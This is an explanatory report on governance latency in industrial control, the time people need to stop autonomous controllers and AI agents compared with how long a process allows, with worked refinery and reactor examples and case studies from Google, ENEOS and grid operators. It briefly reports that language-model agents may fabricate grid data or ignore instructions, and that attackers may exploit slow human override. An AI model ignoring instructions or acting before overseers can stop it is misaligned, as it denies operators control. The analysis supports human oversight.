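# Governance latency in industrial control: when autonomous systems act faster than people can stop them

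## What governance latency means and how to measure it

Governance latency is the time between when an autonomous system can act and when an authorised person can approve, stop or override the action. In industrial control, machines open valves, trip breakers and change pump speeds, usually without prior human approval. Suppose a program cuts the cooling to a chemical reactor, and staff need ten minutes to restore it. The delay could be a nuisance or a disaster, depending on how long the reactor can go without cooling. Part of the delay is technical (alarms, screens, valves) and part is organisational, since staff may have to phone someone for permission.

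### Operational technology

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and furnaces. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the temperature in a tank. A controller, which is a specialised computer, compares the measurement with a target value (the set point) and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. One loop can also supply the set point for another, so a single change may affect several pieces of equipment.

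Human operators work one level up, in the control room, where they watch the process on screens, receive alarms, change set points and send commands. The equipment may be hundreds of kilometres away. Pipelines, water networks and power grids use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which collect readings from distant sites and carry commands back. In one NIST example, the control centre requests data from its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, though alarms can arrive between requests. An operator may therefore be looking at a reading nearly a minute old. Some field devices also act on local programming, without instruction from the centre. The standard example is a protection relay, which detects an electrical fault and disconnects equipment automatically.

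Ordinary control keeps a process near its target. In case it fails, many chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. When a measurement crosses a preset limit, this system brings the process to a safe state, in which it can remain without causing harm. Nobody approves the shutdown when it happens, and the system doesn't need AI to carry it out. Engineers have traditionally kept the safety system physically and logically apart from ordinary control so that a fault in one does not disable the other, though some newer designs let the two communicate.

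NIST's design considerations for OT include two that are hard to satisfy together. Most safety-critical operations need human oversight and control, but people may be unable to meet the timing demands of a process reliably, in which case automatic controllers may be necessary. A plant where both apply has a governance latency problem.

### Khan's definition and three claims

In a February 2026 blog post, *When Autonomous Plants Meet Non-Autonomous Governance*, Muhammad Ali Khan defines governance latency as the gap between when an autonomous system can act and when an organisation can "legitimately approve, stop, or override that action". Khan, who works in OT security, is writing about AI that goes beyond fixed control logic and adjusts set points, isolates equipment, suppresses alarms or triggers a shutdown without waiting for consent. Khan argues that companies still govern such software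 through committees, escalation chains and reviews after the event. These procedures depend on somebody being able to undo a bad action, but revoking a permission does not reverse a physical change once material has flowed or metal has heated.

Khan claims that high governance latency means high systemic risk in plants where many AI agents act. According to Khan, this risk is often invisible in normal operation, when autonomous actions look helpful or harmless, but becomes catastrophic in a disturbance (a sudden departure from normal operation, such as a line fault or a loss of cooling). Khan also claims that attackers exploit the delay, so they don't need to defeat the AI itself.

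The post is a practitioner's argument with no measurements or incident data, so its three claims are hypotheses. Khan writes that OT sites are already deploying agentic systems, meaning AI that selects and carries out actions by itself, but other accounts describe less progress. The IEEE Computer Society describes the path to autonomous control as slow, with most industrial deployments at an early stage. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes fully agentic systems for defending infrastructure as largely conceptual or early-stage. Much of the evidence that could test Khan's claims therefore comes from conventional automation.

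As worded, the first claim is too strong. A ten-minute delay is harmless in a process that allows two hours but fatal in one that allows five minutes, so latency means little until it is compared with the time available. The second claim has a plausible mechanism, which Khan leaves mostly implicit. Nobody needs to stop the machine on an ordinary day, so nobody finds out how long stopping it would take.

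### The latency sum and the latency margin

For an action that somebody needs to stop, the delay divides into four parts:

governance latency = time to notice + time to understand + time to obtain authority + time to carry out the stop

Time to notice includes the wait for a cue to arrive, which polling intervals can lengthen. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* lists that wait separately on its timeline, before diagnosis and the physical work. Time to understand is the time a person needs to work out what the alarm or reading means. Time to obtain authority runs from the decision that a stop is needed until someone entitled to order it does so. The last term includes pressing the button and the time a pump takes to spin up or a valve takes to travel, because nothing changes in the process until then.

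Safety engineers have used similar sums for years, mostly without a separate term for permission. *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention* (Sherry and Bashatah, 2025) adds detection time, reaction time and machine response time for aircraft and cars. Leaving out permission matters little there, because a pilot or driver seldom has to ask anyone before taking over. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a method closer to control-room work in its risk assessments of nuclear plants. This 2022 method for analysing human error divides a human action into detection, understanding, decisionmaking and execution, plus coordination where several teams are involved. The last of the six steps in decisionmaking is to "communicate and authorize the decision". The method therefore includes permission, but only as part of a larger item, where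 a long wait for a manager could go unnoticed.

The other quantity is the intervention window: the time from an action, or from the first sign of trouble, to the point after which harm can no longer be prevented. It depends on the physics of the process and is related to what engineers call process safety time. Subtracting one from the other gives

latency margin = intervention window − governance latency

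If the margin is negative, the person cannot prevent the harm, however alert or well trained. The latency and the window have to be measured from the same event, and their end points have to be consistent. An engineer may end the window at the last moment when pressing the button would prevent the harm, or at the last moment when a change in the process would. In the first case, the window already allows for the equipment's response time, so counting that time again in the latency would make the margin look worse than it is.

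Nuclear engineers have calculated such a margin. In *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009) simulated a two-loop pressurised water reactor in three emergencies that required operators to start equipment by hand, such as auxiliary feedwater pumps. For each emergency, they estimated the latest an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, then compared that window with the time needed to perform the action. The window was longer, and they called the difference "additional available time".

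An invented example shows how much can depend on one term. An optimisation program in a chemical plant reduces the cooling flow to a reactor to save energy. If full flow is not restored within 600 seconds, nothing can stop the reactor from overheating. The operator needs the shift supervisor's permission to override the program.

| | Supervisor answers at once | Supervisor misses the first call | Operator may act alone |
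|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Understand | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Obtain authority | 240 | 360 | 0 |
| Carry out the stop | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Governance latency | 570 | 690 | 330 |
| Latency margin | +30 | −90 | +270 |

A single missed call makes an otherwise successful rescue fail. Changing who may give the order saves four minutes here, while faster software on the operator's screen might save 20 or 30 seconds.

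Real delays vary from one occasion to the next, and so do windows. The NRC method treats the time required and the time available as probability distributions, and calculates the chance P<sub>t</sub> that the first exceeds the second. It combines this with P<sub>c</sub>, the chance that people make a mistake even though they have enough time:

P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose the supervisor in the invented plant misses the first call 10% of the time and the operator errs 2% of the time. Then P = 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or about 12%. The average margin is still positive, at 18 seconds, which shows that an average is a poor guide. Sherry and Bashatah propose that designers should show that the chance of finishing too late is below 0.1%. The NRC also counts time pressure as a cause of error, so a thin margin can raise P<sub>c</sub> as well as P<sub>t</sub>.

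A successful drill is not enough to show that a crew can reliably act in time. In its 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires at nuclear plants, the NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. Completing an action in time during a demonstration shows that it is feasible. For it to be reliable, there must also be spare time to allow for smoke, noise, a failed radio, a slower crew, or a first attempt that goes wrong.

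In some cases no amount of practice would help. Sherry and Bashatah examined ten rear-end collisions in a study of vehicle automation. Harder braking would have prevented three of them. In the other seven, the latency margin was negative from the start. They found that the driver could not have avoided these crashes, because the car would have had to slow at more than 0.7 g.

### Why the stop has to be legitimate

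In a plant, the person who can stop a machine often needs someone else's permission to do so. An operator within reach of the stop button may still need a supervisor's consent, because many OT processes run continuously and an unplanned halt is expensive. NIST notes that owners often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Security staff can have even less authority. Khan points out that they may detect an intrusion and understand its consequences but still have to escalate before they can isolate anything.

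If anybody could order a stop, an intruder could too, and NIST lists unauthorised commands that disable or shut down equipment among the incidents an OT system may face. Some of the time spent on authority protects against such commands. Khan's remedy is "explicit kill authority, not just kill switches", meaning a designated person with both the power and the duty to stop the system. The right-hand column of the table gives the timings for this arrangement in seconds.

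For any plant, it helps to record both how soon someone could physically stop the process and how soon someone authorized to stop it could do so. The difference is the delay added by requiring authorization. An operator who breaks the rules may well save the reactor, but a company cannot count on that when it calculates its margin. In robotics, *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test of "human override latency", which checks whether an intervention arrives in time and through the proper channel.

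Few measurements isolate the human share of the delay. *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI* (2026) reports one from a simulation of drones watching for wildfires, where human review made up 28% of the delay before an alert under normal load. The same paper reports that all governance-related delay made up at most 8% of total detection latency. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing when timing began.

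### Approval before, during and in advance

How much the delay matters depends on how a person controls the system. Under prior approval (human in the loop), the system waits for a person to approve each action. Under a veto (human on the loop), the system acts unless a person stops it. Under advance approval, a person permits a defined class of actions beforehand, within stated limits called the operating envelope.

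A veto works only if the latency margin leaves a person time to use it. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute about military systems, argues that if a machine finishes an action before a human can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. The supervisor is present and accountable for the result but had no part in the decision. For high-stakes actions, Oktenli proposes that the system wait a fixed period for authorisation and abort if none comes.

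That works where doing nothing is safe, as it usually is when the alternative is firing a weapon. In a plant or a grid, doing nothing can itself cause the damage. Yazdinejad and colleagues use the phrase "governance latency gap" for this problem, in which safe operation needs an action faster than people can authorise it. In their example, a grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent a cascade (a sequence in which each disconnection or failure helps cause the next), while the procedures for approving that step take minutes or longer. The reactor emergencies that Prošek and colleagues simulated are a slower and wholly conventional case of the same problem, since the supply of cooling water depended on a person acting.

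So delay does harm when a machine acts wrongly before anyone can stop it, or when a necessary action waits for a person and comes too late. Khan writes mainly about the first kind of harm. Requiring a signature for every action would prevent many unwanted actions but also delay necessary ones.

Advance approval tries to avoid this problem by having people make the decision beforehand, when they have more time. Protection relays already work that way. Engineers choose the settings in advance, and the relay disconnects a faulty line without waiting for approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software security, recommends the same for decisions too fast for consultation, provided the organisation can reverse the action within a time it can tolerate. In physical processes, this is often impossible. Advance approval also removes only the wait for permission to act. If an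 approved action turns out to be wrong, someone still has to notice the problem, understand it, get the authority to override the action and make the stop take effect, with no more time than before.

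## What acts without a person in industrial control, and how fast

Protection relays are one of several kinds of equipment that act under advance approval. The table lists the main layers of control in plants and grids, roughly from fastest to slowest. A programmable controller is a rugged computer that runs control loops and step-by-step machine sequences. Automatic generation control is software that grid operators use to adjust the output of power plants so that supply matches demand. An optimiser changes the set points of the control loops beneath it to make a process cheaper or steadier to run.

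| Layer | Typical speed | Example of an action | Who approves each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay | 0.05 to 0.1 seconds from fault to disconnection | Disconnects a power line after a short circuit | Nobody |
| Programmable controller | 0.001 to 0.1 seconds per cycle | Stops a pump when its supply tank runs low | Nobody |
| Safety trip | One to several seconds | Cuts off the fuel when a furnace flame goes out | Nobody |
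| Automatic generation control | A new signal every 2 to 6 seconds | Raises a hydropower plant's output when demand grows | Nobody |
| Supervisory system (SCADA) | Seconds to minutes | Operates distant switches to restore supply around a damaged cable | An operator, except in pre-programmed sequences |
| Optimiser | One minute to several hours between changes | Reduces the steam supply to a distillation column | Nobody in automatic mode, an operator in advisory mode |
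| Agent built on a language model | Seconds to minutes per answer | Flags a problem in a request to take a power line out of service | Usually a person |

The times given for relays and trips include how long the breaker or valve takes to move, but those for a programmable controller cover only its cycle of reading inputs, calculating and sending a command.

Most of this technology is old. Relays have disconnected faulty lines since the early twentieth century, and a computer at Texaco's Port Arthur refinery in Texas was adjusting set points by 1959. Programmable controllers reached factories around 1970. Only the language-model agents and a few optimisers that learn by trial and error are wholly new.

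In the fastest layers, machines act alone because nobody could approve the action in time. Optimisers change set points every few minutes, which is slow enough for a person to check each change. At the two best-documented AI installations, a Google data centre system and a Japanese chemical plant, people did check the changes before the software took over. The companies made the switch for convenience and savings, so they could in principle reverse it.

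A person who can keep up with approvals may still be too slow to stop a bad action. If an optimiser acts every five minutes and a stop takes 330 seconds (the best case in the invented reactor example), the optimiser will act once more before the stop takes effect.

### What learned controllers and agents change

An engineer can look up how much current, and for how long, will make a relay disconnect a line, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such list of settings. During training, the program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results such as steady quality or low energy use. This produces a rule for choosing an action in any state of the process, but the rule consists of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Engineers still decide which valves the program may move and how far, but the program chooses the combination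 of moves within those limits.

Staff at the Japanese plant, interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, said the AI operated the valves in ways they had not thought of. At Google, the software surprised the data centre's operators by learning to use winter weather to make colder water than usual. Both actions were useful, but an operator seeing one for the first time can't easily tell it from the start of a fault, and so probably needs longer to understand what is happening.

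ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, says in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that it has been slow to adopt AI models, in part because they are hard to interpret and explain. Power system experts rely on their own knowledge and may hesitate to trust a recommendation whose reasoning they can't follow.

A third change, partly a matter of degree, is that some newer systems coordinate different kinds of equipment. Automatic generation control has long adjusted many power plants at once, but it only raises or lowers their output. Before stopping one of the newer systems, an operator may have to work out how several of its adjustments fit together, and perhaps consult the people responsible for each unit.

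An agent built on a language model chooses which programs to call and in what order, so its steps can vary from one run to the next. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports remarks that Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, made at an engineering conference in 2026. Anderson warned that language models can make up types of grid data and may ignore instructions. Anderson also said that agents working in real time need guaranteed fresh data, because stale readings lead to invalid answers.

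### Cooling at Google's data centres

Google's cooling system is the clearest early example of a move from requiring human approval to allowing a human veto. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended changes to the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in data centres, and managers decided whether to make them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that by August 2018 the program was making the changes itself at several sites. The operators had wanted this because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

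*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a program that controlled data centre cooling autonomously. Every five minutes, the program took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded low-confidence actions and any that broke the operators' safety limits. It then sent the best remaining actions to the data centre, where a local control system checked them against a second set of limits before carrying them out.

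Operators could leave AI control at any time, and their commands overrode the AI's. When they did, the local system gradually returned to conventional rules to avoid sudden changes in the cooling. It switched automatically if the AI broke a safety limit.

These limits reduced the energy savings. MIT Technology Review reported that the advisory version saved around 40% of cooling energy. Under direct control, savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they gave up some energy savings by keeping the automatic version within a narrower operating range for safety. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

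### The ENEOS distillation column

The best evidence from a chemical plant comes from Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation column. Conventional controls could not manage two of the column's valves well, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, proposed a joint test to show that a reinforcement-learning program it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology could control a real plant. ENEOS Materials' managers suggested this column.

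Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, described the project at a Yokogawa conference in 2026. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers first trained the program in a simulator built from plant data, and trained it further if its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, the program moved the valves directly. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover or off-specification product.

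Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system after almost a year of further testing. According to Sakura, the system has now run for more than four years, including regular maintenance shutdowns, and the model has caused no problems. In the first year, the system handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control.

The AI works within rule-based limits, and the existing alarms and safety systems remain active. An operator can take over simply by switching the AI off and returning to the plant's ordinary control system. That system never handled the two valves well, so somebody presumably has to go back to adjusting them by hand, and after four years some operators may be out of practice. Neither Sakura nor the staff Yokogawa interviewed said how often the AI moves the valves or how long a takeover lasts.

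In the interviews, staff said that several operators phoned a member of the production team during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, even though they had the means to stop it and the plan allowed them to. Those calls count as time to obtain authority in the latency sum, but nobody reported how long they took. The staff also said that operators later became comfortable with the system, so they presumably made fewer calls.

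The run had no takeovers, which is good evidence that the controller works, but it also means ENEOS could not use the run to measure an emergency takeover. This fits Khan's claim that the delay goes unnoticed in normal operation, although four years of normal operation also suggest that this controller seldom needs stopping.

ENEOS managers and operators have described all this under their own names, which is not true of most other cases. But Yokogawa published the interviews and sponsored the Control Global coverage, so these accounts aren't independent evidence.

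### Systems known mainly from vendors' announcements

At Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several coordinated AI agents control the process that removes acid gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. Yokogawa (2025), which supplied the system, says the agents went into service in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. It reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, and a large drop in manual intervention.

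This goes further than controlling two valves at ENEOS, since the agents cover several sections of the process, but much less is known about it. Yokogawa called the results initial and said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The company connected the agents to the plant's existing control system so that they could rely on its safety functions, but did not say how often the agents act or how an operator would take over. The Aramco executive quoted in the announcement spoke about efficiency in general terms, without figures.

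Experion Cognition, a platform from the US automation company Honeywell, uses agents that act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal conditions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International*. Borouge is a petrochemical company with a large site at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. An earlier pilot there could handle specific failures in a furnace and a gas redistillation unit without human intervention, according to a vendor's account in Manufacturing Tomorrow.

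Borouge's chief operating officer called its Ruwais project the petrochemical industry's "first AI autonomous operations". That seems to conflict with ENEOS's experience, where AI had been running a column since 2022. ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais* describes the Ruwais work as a live proof of concept, with commercial sales planned for the third quarter of 2026. In pilots, a related Honeywell assistant predicted incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. If that holds elsewhere, operators could gain several minutes of warning, far more than most alarm-screen changes would give.

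A system that acts during failures is also harder to oversee than one that reduces steam use, because the plant is already changing quickly and the operator has to judge the system's response as well as the original fault.

### AI in grid control rooms

Grid operators mostly use AI to advise people. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, runs one of the few systems of language-model agents in daily use. Each day CAISO receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro, an executive at the software supplier OATI, writes that the agents now analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night and flag anomalies. Another agent monitors critical outages continuously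 and sends alerts.

These agents make recommendations but don't switch anything. A reviewer sees the evidence behind each recommendation and makes the final decision. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, another OATI executive said in 2025, when CAISO was still testing the agents one at a time, that California would be the first state to actively manage outages with AI. The system has reached production, but "manage" overstates its role, which is to check requests.

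A pilot in eastern China appears to go further. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning in Xinchang County. On 12 June 2026, strong sunshine produced so much solar power that electricity began flowing backwards through the local network. The agent issued commands to halt hydropower units and changed the operation of five lines, which ended the reverse flow.

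Here the software affected both generation and the network in a single response. Xinhua, China's state news agency, calls the response instant and the line changes automatic, but does not say whether a dispatcher approved the commands to the hydropower units or how a dispatcher could override them. Without those facts, we cannot tell whether the pilot runs under prior approval, a veto or advance approval.

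Elsewhere, AI has a more limited role. In August 2025 ERCOT was using machine learning to forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and was developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Argonne National Laboratory, in the United States, has tested a language-model assistant called GridMind on standard models of power grids. GridMind ran trusted calculation tools and explained the results to the user. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, published by the international engineering association CIGRE, reports a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. CIGRE then selected five applications as mature or interesting. These included forecasting, alarm management and visual inspection, and all five fitted into a human operator's existing work.

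### How common autonomous control is

Surveys differ widely on how autonomous industrial control is, largely because they count different things. The highest figure, an average autonomy level of 3.52 out of 5, comes from Schneider Electric, which sells industrial automation. It reported the figure in March 2026 after surveying 400 energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* explains the scale, which the consultancy ARC Advisory Group devised. At level 3, automation detects defined abnormal conditions and corrects them within programmed limits. At level 4, it makes some decisions alone, such as switching to standby equipment when a pump fails.

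Programmable controllers have started standby pumps for decades, so a plant could score well on this scale without any AI, and the average is poor evidence that learned controllers are widespread. The same article concludes that most chemical plants are still making incremental progress. Sundeep Ravande, who runs a company selling software to such plants, said that many of its customers still work with paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

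Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing* reports that 18% of surveyed manufacturers used "physical AI" or closed-loop systems. This category can include robots as well as process control, and a company with only one such machine may count itself as a user.

In 2026, Advania, an IT services company, surveyed how industrial data networks are managed in Finland. These networks carry messages between controllers, control rooms and other systems. The survey found that AI's independent role was still very small, according to ETN, a Finnish electronics publication. Timo Lindfors, who heads Advania's network business, said that year that he knew of no Finnish OT site where AI changed the network without human approval. At many critical sites, a second expert has to check even a human expert's changes first. Lindfors expects companies to start by giving AI narrow tasks with manageable consequences, and he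 wants it to present a plan for undoing each change before making it.

ETN gives no sample size or percentages, and the survey did not cover the control of physical processes. An AI system that is not allowed to reconfigure a network switch could still be adjusting a valve. The caution is still relevant because a wrong network change can halt production.

Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, asked 54 organisations in critical sectors about AI of every kind. In its *Laajat tulokset* (2026), 19% said they used autonomous systems, such as agents that can make their own decisions. Those could be office tools or plant controllers, and Traficom calls the results indicative. The share planning to use AI in tasks critical to their core business, 47%, is more telling for the next few years; 29% of current AI users already did so.

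Companies that want autonomous control tend to follow the same order of steps as ENEOS. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that the German chemical company Evonik is working with Siemens on systems that first observe or advise, and later act within defined safety limits. In Schneider Electric's survey, executives named high initial cost as the main barrier to wider use, and 27% cited resistance to organisational change. Old equipment is another obstacle. A controller that works at one site may need extensive changes at another with a different control system and working practices.

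*Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) reports that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools outside official deployments, often without clear rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems. Krans and Idzikowski work for an automation firm and give no numbers. If they are right, a survey of executives would miss some of this use, and so would a company's own list of systems that somebody must be able to stop.

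## How much time a process allows before harm

Engineers who design automatic trips already estimate how long a process can go before harm, which they call the process safety time. In IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, it runs from a failure in the process or its ordinary controls to the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) cites a note in the standard that this time is a property of the process only, so a faster computer does not lengthen it. A Siemens manual, *Configuring the safety program*, describes it as the time for which a process can be "left to its own devices" without danger.

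### From failure to hazardous event

Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations*, describes the usual sequence. Something fails, such as a valve or a power supply, and a temperature, pressure or level starts to drift. The ordinary control system acts to correct the drift. If that doesn't work, the measurement reaches the alarm point, where an operator should step in. If the drift continues, the measurement reaches the trip point, where the safety system acts automatically, for example by closing a shutdown valve. Relief valves are the last protection against too much pressure before the hazardous event occurs.

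Nobody knows exactly when a vessel will burst, so engineers often use its design limit as the end point. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, do this for a chemical plant. The sequence then gives

process safety time = time to trip + time available for the trip to respond

Gould does not consider the total particularly useful by itself. The safety system does nothing until the process reaches the trip point, so its designers need to know the second term.

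Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, gives the design rule:

sensor response + logic response + final-element response < process safety time − potential trip delay

The final element is the part that does the physical work, usually a valve or a motor switch. The allowance for trip delay covers tolerance in the setting, since a trip set for 400°C may act slightly above that. Dearden starts counting at the trip point, so "process safety time" here means only the second term of Gould's sum.

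The three response times are the ones engineers expect at the end of the equipment's service period, because valves begin to stick and deposits slow sensors. A common rule of thumb is that the total should be less than half the time available. Dearden finds this somewhat arbitrary, since over ten years it leaves room for the response to slow by 7% every year, and slowing at that rate would raise questions about the design. For equipment in clean service, Dearden suggests allowing 2% a year, which would let a new trip use about 82% of the available time.

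Valves usually take up the largest share of a safety system's response time. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, starts from a default of ten seconds: one for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. Most processes allow much longer than that, but a compressor spinning too fast may allow only a second or two.

### Loss of spray water at a refinery

Gould's worked example, in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), comes from a heat and power plant at a large UK refinery. It is conventional automation, without AI. The plant lowers the pressure of steam and sprays water into it, which cools it to 230°C. New pipework there can take 480°C, but it joins older carbon-steel pipe with a design limit of 280°C. If the spray fails, a trip has to shut off the steam before the wall of the old pipe gets that hot. Gould simulated a total loss of spray water:

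| Time after the failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Steam reaches 280°C |
| 3 minutes 47 seconds | Steam reaches 400°C, the trip point |
| 5 minutes 6 seconds | Pipe wall reaches 280°C, its design limit |

The steam exceeds the old pipe's temperature limit almost at once, but the metal takes another five minutes to reach it. Nearly all the available time comes from the heat that the pipe can absorb. The time to trip is 3 minutes 47 seconds, which leaves a margin of 1 minute 19 seconds.

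The trip needs an estimated 15 to 60 seconds. Heat takes 5 to 40 seconds to pass through the metal sleeve around the sensor, the logic and signals take up to 2 seconds, and the 18-inch valve takes 9 to 18 seconds to close. This leaves 19 to 64 seconds to spare, which Gould judges sufficient, subject to a check by an instrumentation engineer. The check matters because the trip time could grow. At Dearden's growth rates, the slowest estimate would rise over ten years to about 73 seconds at 2% a year, which would still fit, or to about two minutes at 7% a year, when the valve would close too late.

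### The dispute over the term

In a podcast recorded in January 2025, Marszal, who sits on the IEC 61511 committee, said that engineers misuse "process safety time" so often that the committee had defined a new term, maximum equipment response time (MERT). Marszal's example is a reactor whose cooling pump fails. Coolant keeps flowing for a while, then heat builds up, the temperature leaves its normal range, and the sensor eventually gets hot enough to set off the trip. The safety system cannot respond during this delay, which may last minutes.

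An engineer who overlooks this can buy equipment that is far too slow. In the steam plant, a trip that took four minutes would close the valve 7 minutes 47 seconds after the failure, even though four minutes is shorter than the process safety time of 5 minutes 6 seconds. By then the pipe would have been over its limit for more than two and a half minutes.

Other engineers have used the old term for different intervals. Akintoye and Harrow start at the alarm point. Another standard, IEC 61508, starts at the failure but stops at the time by which protective action has to be complete, according to Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. Applied to the total loss of spray water, the definitions give very different answers:

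| Definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Failure | Hazardous event | 5 min 6 s |
| IEC 61508 | Failure | Last moment to complete the action | At most 5 min 6 s |
| Akintoye and Harrow | Alarm point (here 280°C) | Design limit | 5 min |
| Dearden | Trip point | Hazardous event | 1 min 19 s |
| MERT, as Marszal explains it | Sensor itself reaches the trip point | Hazardous event | 39 to 74 s |

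The last two give the same spare time if engineers count consistently. MERT starts after the heat has reached the sensor, so engineers subtract only the 10 to 20 seconds for the logic, signals and valve, which again leaves 19 to 64 seconds.

The future of the term is less clear. The podcast's written summary says the committee is retiring it altogether, but in the recording Marszal says it will survive because so many people use it. Kenexis' *Determining Process Safety Time (now MERT) Focus on Fired Heater Applications* repeats that MERT will replace the term, though there the E stands for "event". Marszal expected the new edition in 2026. The IEC 61511 document set that IEC (2026) published in February still contained the 2016 edition.

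A plant may also have no reliable estimate of this time. Barnard and Creel (2015), in *Impacts of process safety time on layer of protection analysis*, write that engineers often defer or overlook the estimate. Kenexis warns that some results are stated to a tenth of a second but rest on assumptions that could make them wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Could an operator have replaced the trip?

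If the steam plant had no automatic trip, an operator would have to close the same slow valve, based on readings from the same slow sensor. An operator acting on a reading of 400°C would have between 20 and 65 seconds to notice it, understand it, get any permission needed and give the command, which is too little time to rely on.

An alarm at 280°C would sound five minutes before the pipe reached its limit, leaving the operator between 4 minutes and 4 minutes 45 seconds after the equipment's delays. The operator in the invented reactor example, who needed 210 seconds to notice and understand the problem, would have enough time if free to act alone, but not if they had to wait another 240 seconds for a supervisor.

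But the steam also passes 280°C in a milder failure, where shutting down may be the wrong response. The plant has two supplies of spray water, at high and medium pressure. If only the high-pressure supply fails, the control system can spray more medium-pressure water and keep the plant running. Recovering from an unnecessary shutdown could take several shifts, because pipes and valves have to cool and warm slowly to avoid damage.

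Gould solved this with two trip points. At 280°C a timer starts, and the system shuts down if the steam hasn't cooled within five minutes. At 400°C it shuts down immediately. In the simulation of the milder failure the steam levelled off at 393°C, so only a total loss of spray water reached the higher trip point. An operator would have to judge which failure was happening from how fast the temperature rose, knowing that a mistake would either damage the pipe or disrupt the refinery for days. Waiting for 400°C to be sure would take most of the five minutes.

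Akintoye and Harrow reached a similar conclusion about a xylene column and its associated equipment. They simulated a hot compressor, high column pressure and a low liquid level. In all three cases, the time between the alarm and the limit was well below the 20 to 30 minutes an industry guideline recommends for an operator to respond, so they could not count an alarm as effective protection. The steam alarm would not count under that guideline either.

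### Why the window shrinks in a disturbance

Akintoye and Harrow make their first estimate with a simple formula, before refining it by simulation:

time available = (value at the limit − value at the alarm point) ÷ rate of change

Their compressor has an alarm at 80°C and a limit of 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have ten minutes. If an earlier problem had already pushed it to 100°C and it were rising by 8°C a minute, the operator would have two and a half minutes.

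Disturbances tend both to use up whatever the plant had in reserve, such as room in a tank or a pipe's capacity to absorb heat, and to make conditions change faster. PTQ also describes the milder of the two steam failures, in which the steam takes 44 seconds to reach 280°C and the pipe wall takes 6 minutes 56 seconds. Losing both water supplies cuts those times to 6 seconds and 5 minutes 6 seconds. Even losing only the high-pressure water can make the incoming steam hotter while leaving less water to cool it, because the equipment upstream uses the same water.

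A disturbance can also push a plant towards several limits at once. Akintoye and Harrow simulated their three problems one at a time, but a power failure, for example, could cause more than one. The operator then has to act before the plant reaches the first limit, while distracted by the other alarms. Protecting one piece of equipment may endanger others. At the refinery, shutting off the steam saves the pipe, but it could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns elsewhere on the site.

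Khan claims that slow governance looks harmless until there is a disturbance. The best argument for this is that a supervisor takes just as long to answer the phone when a reactor is heating faster.

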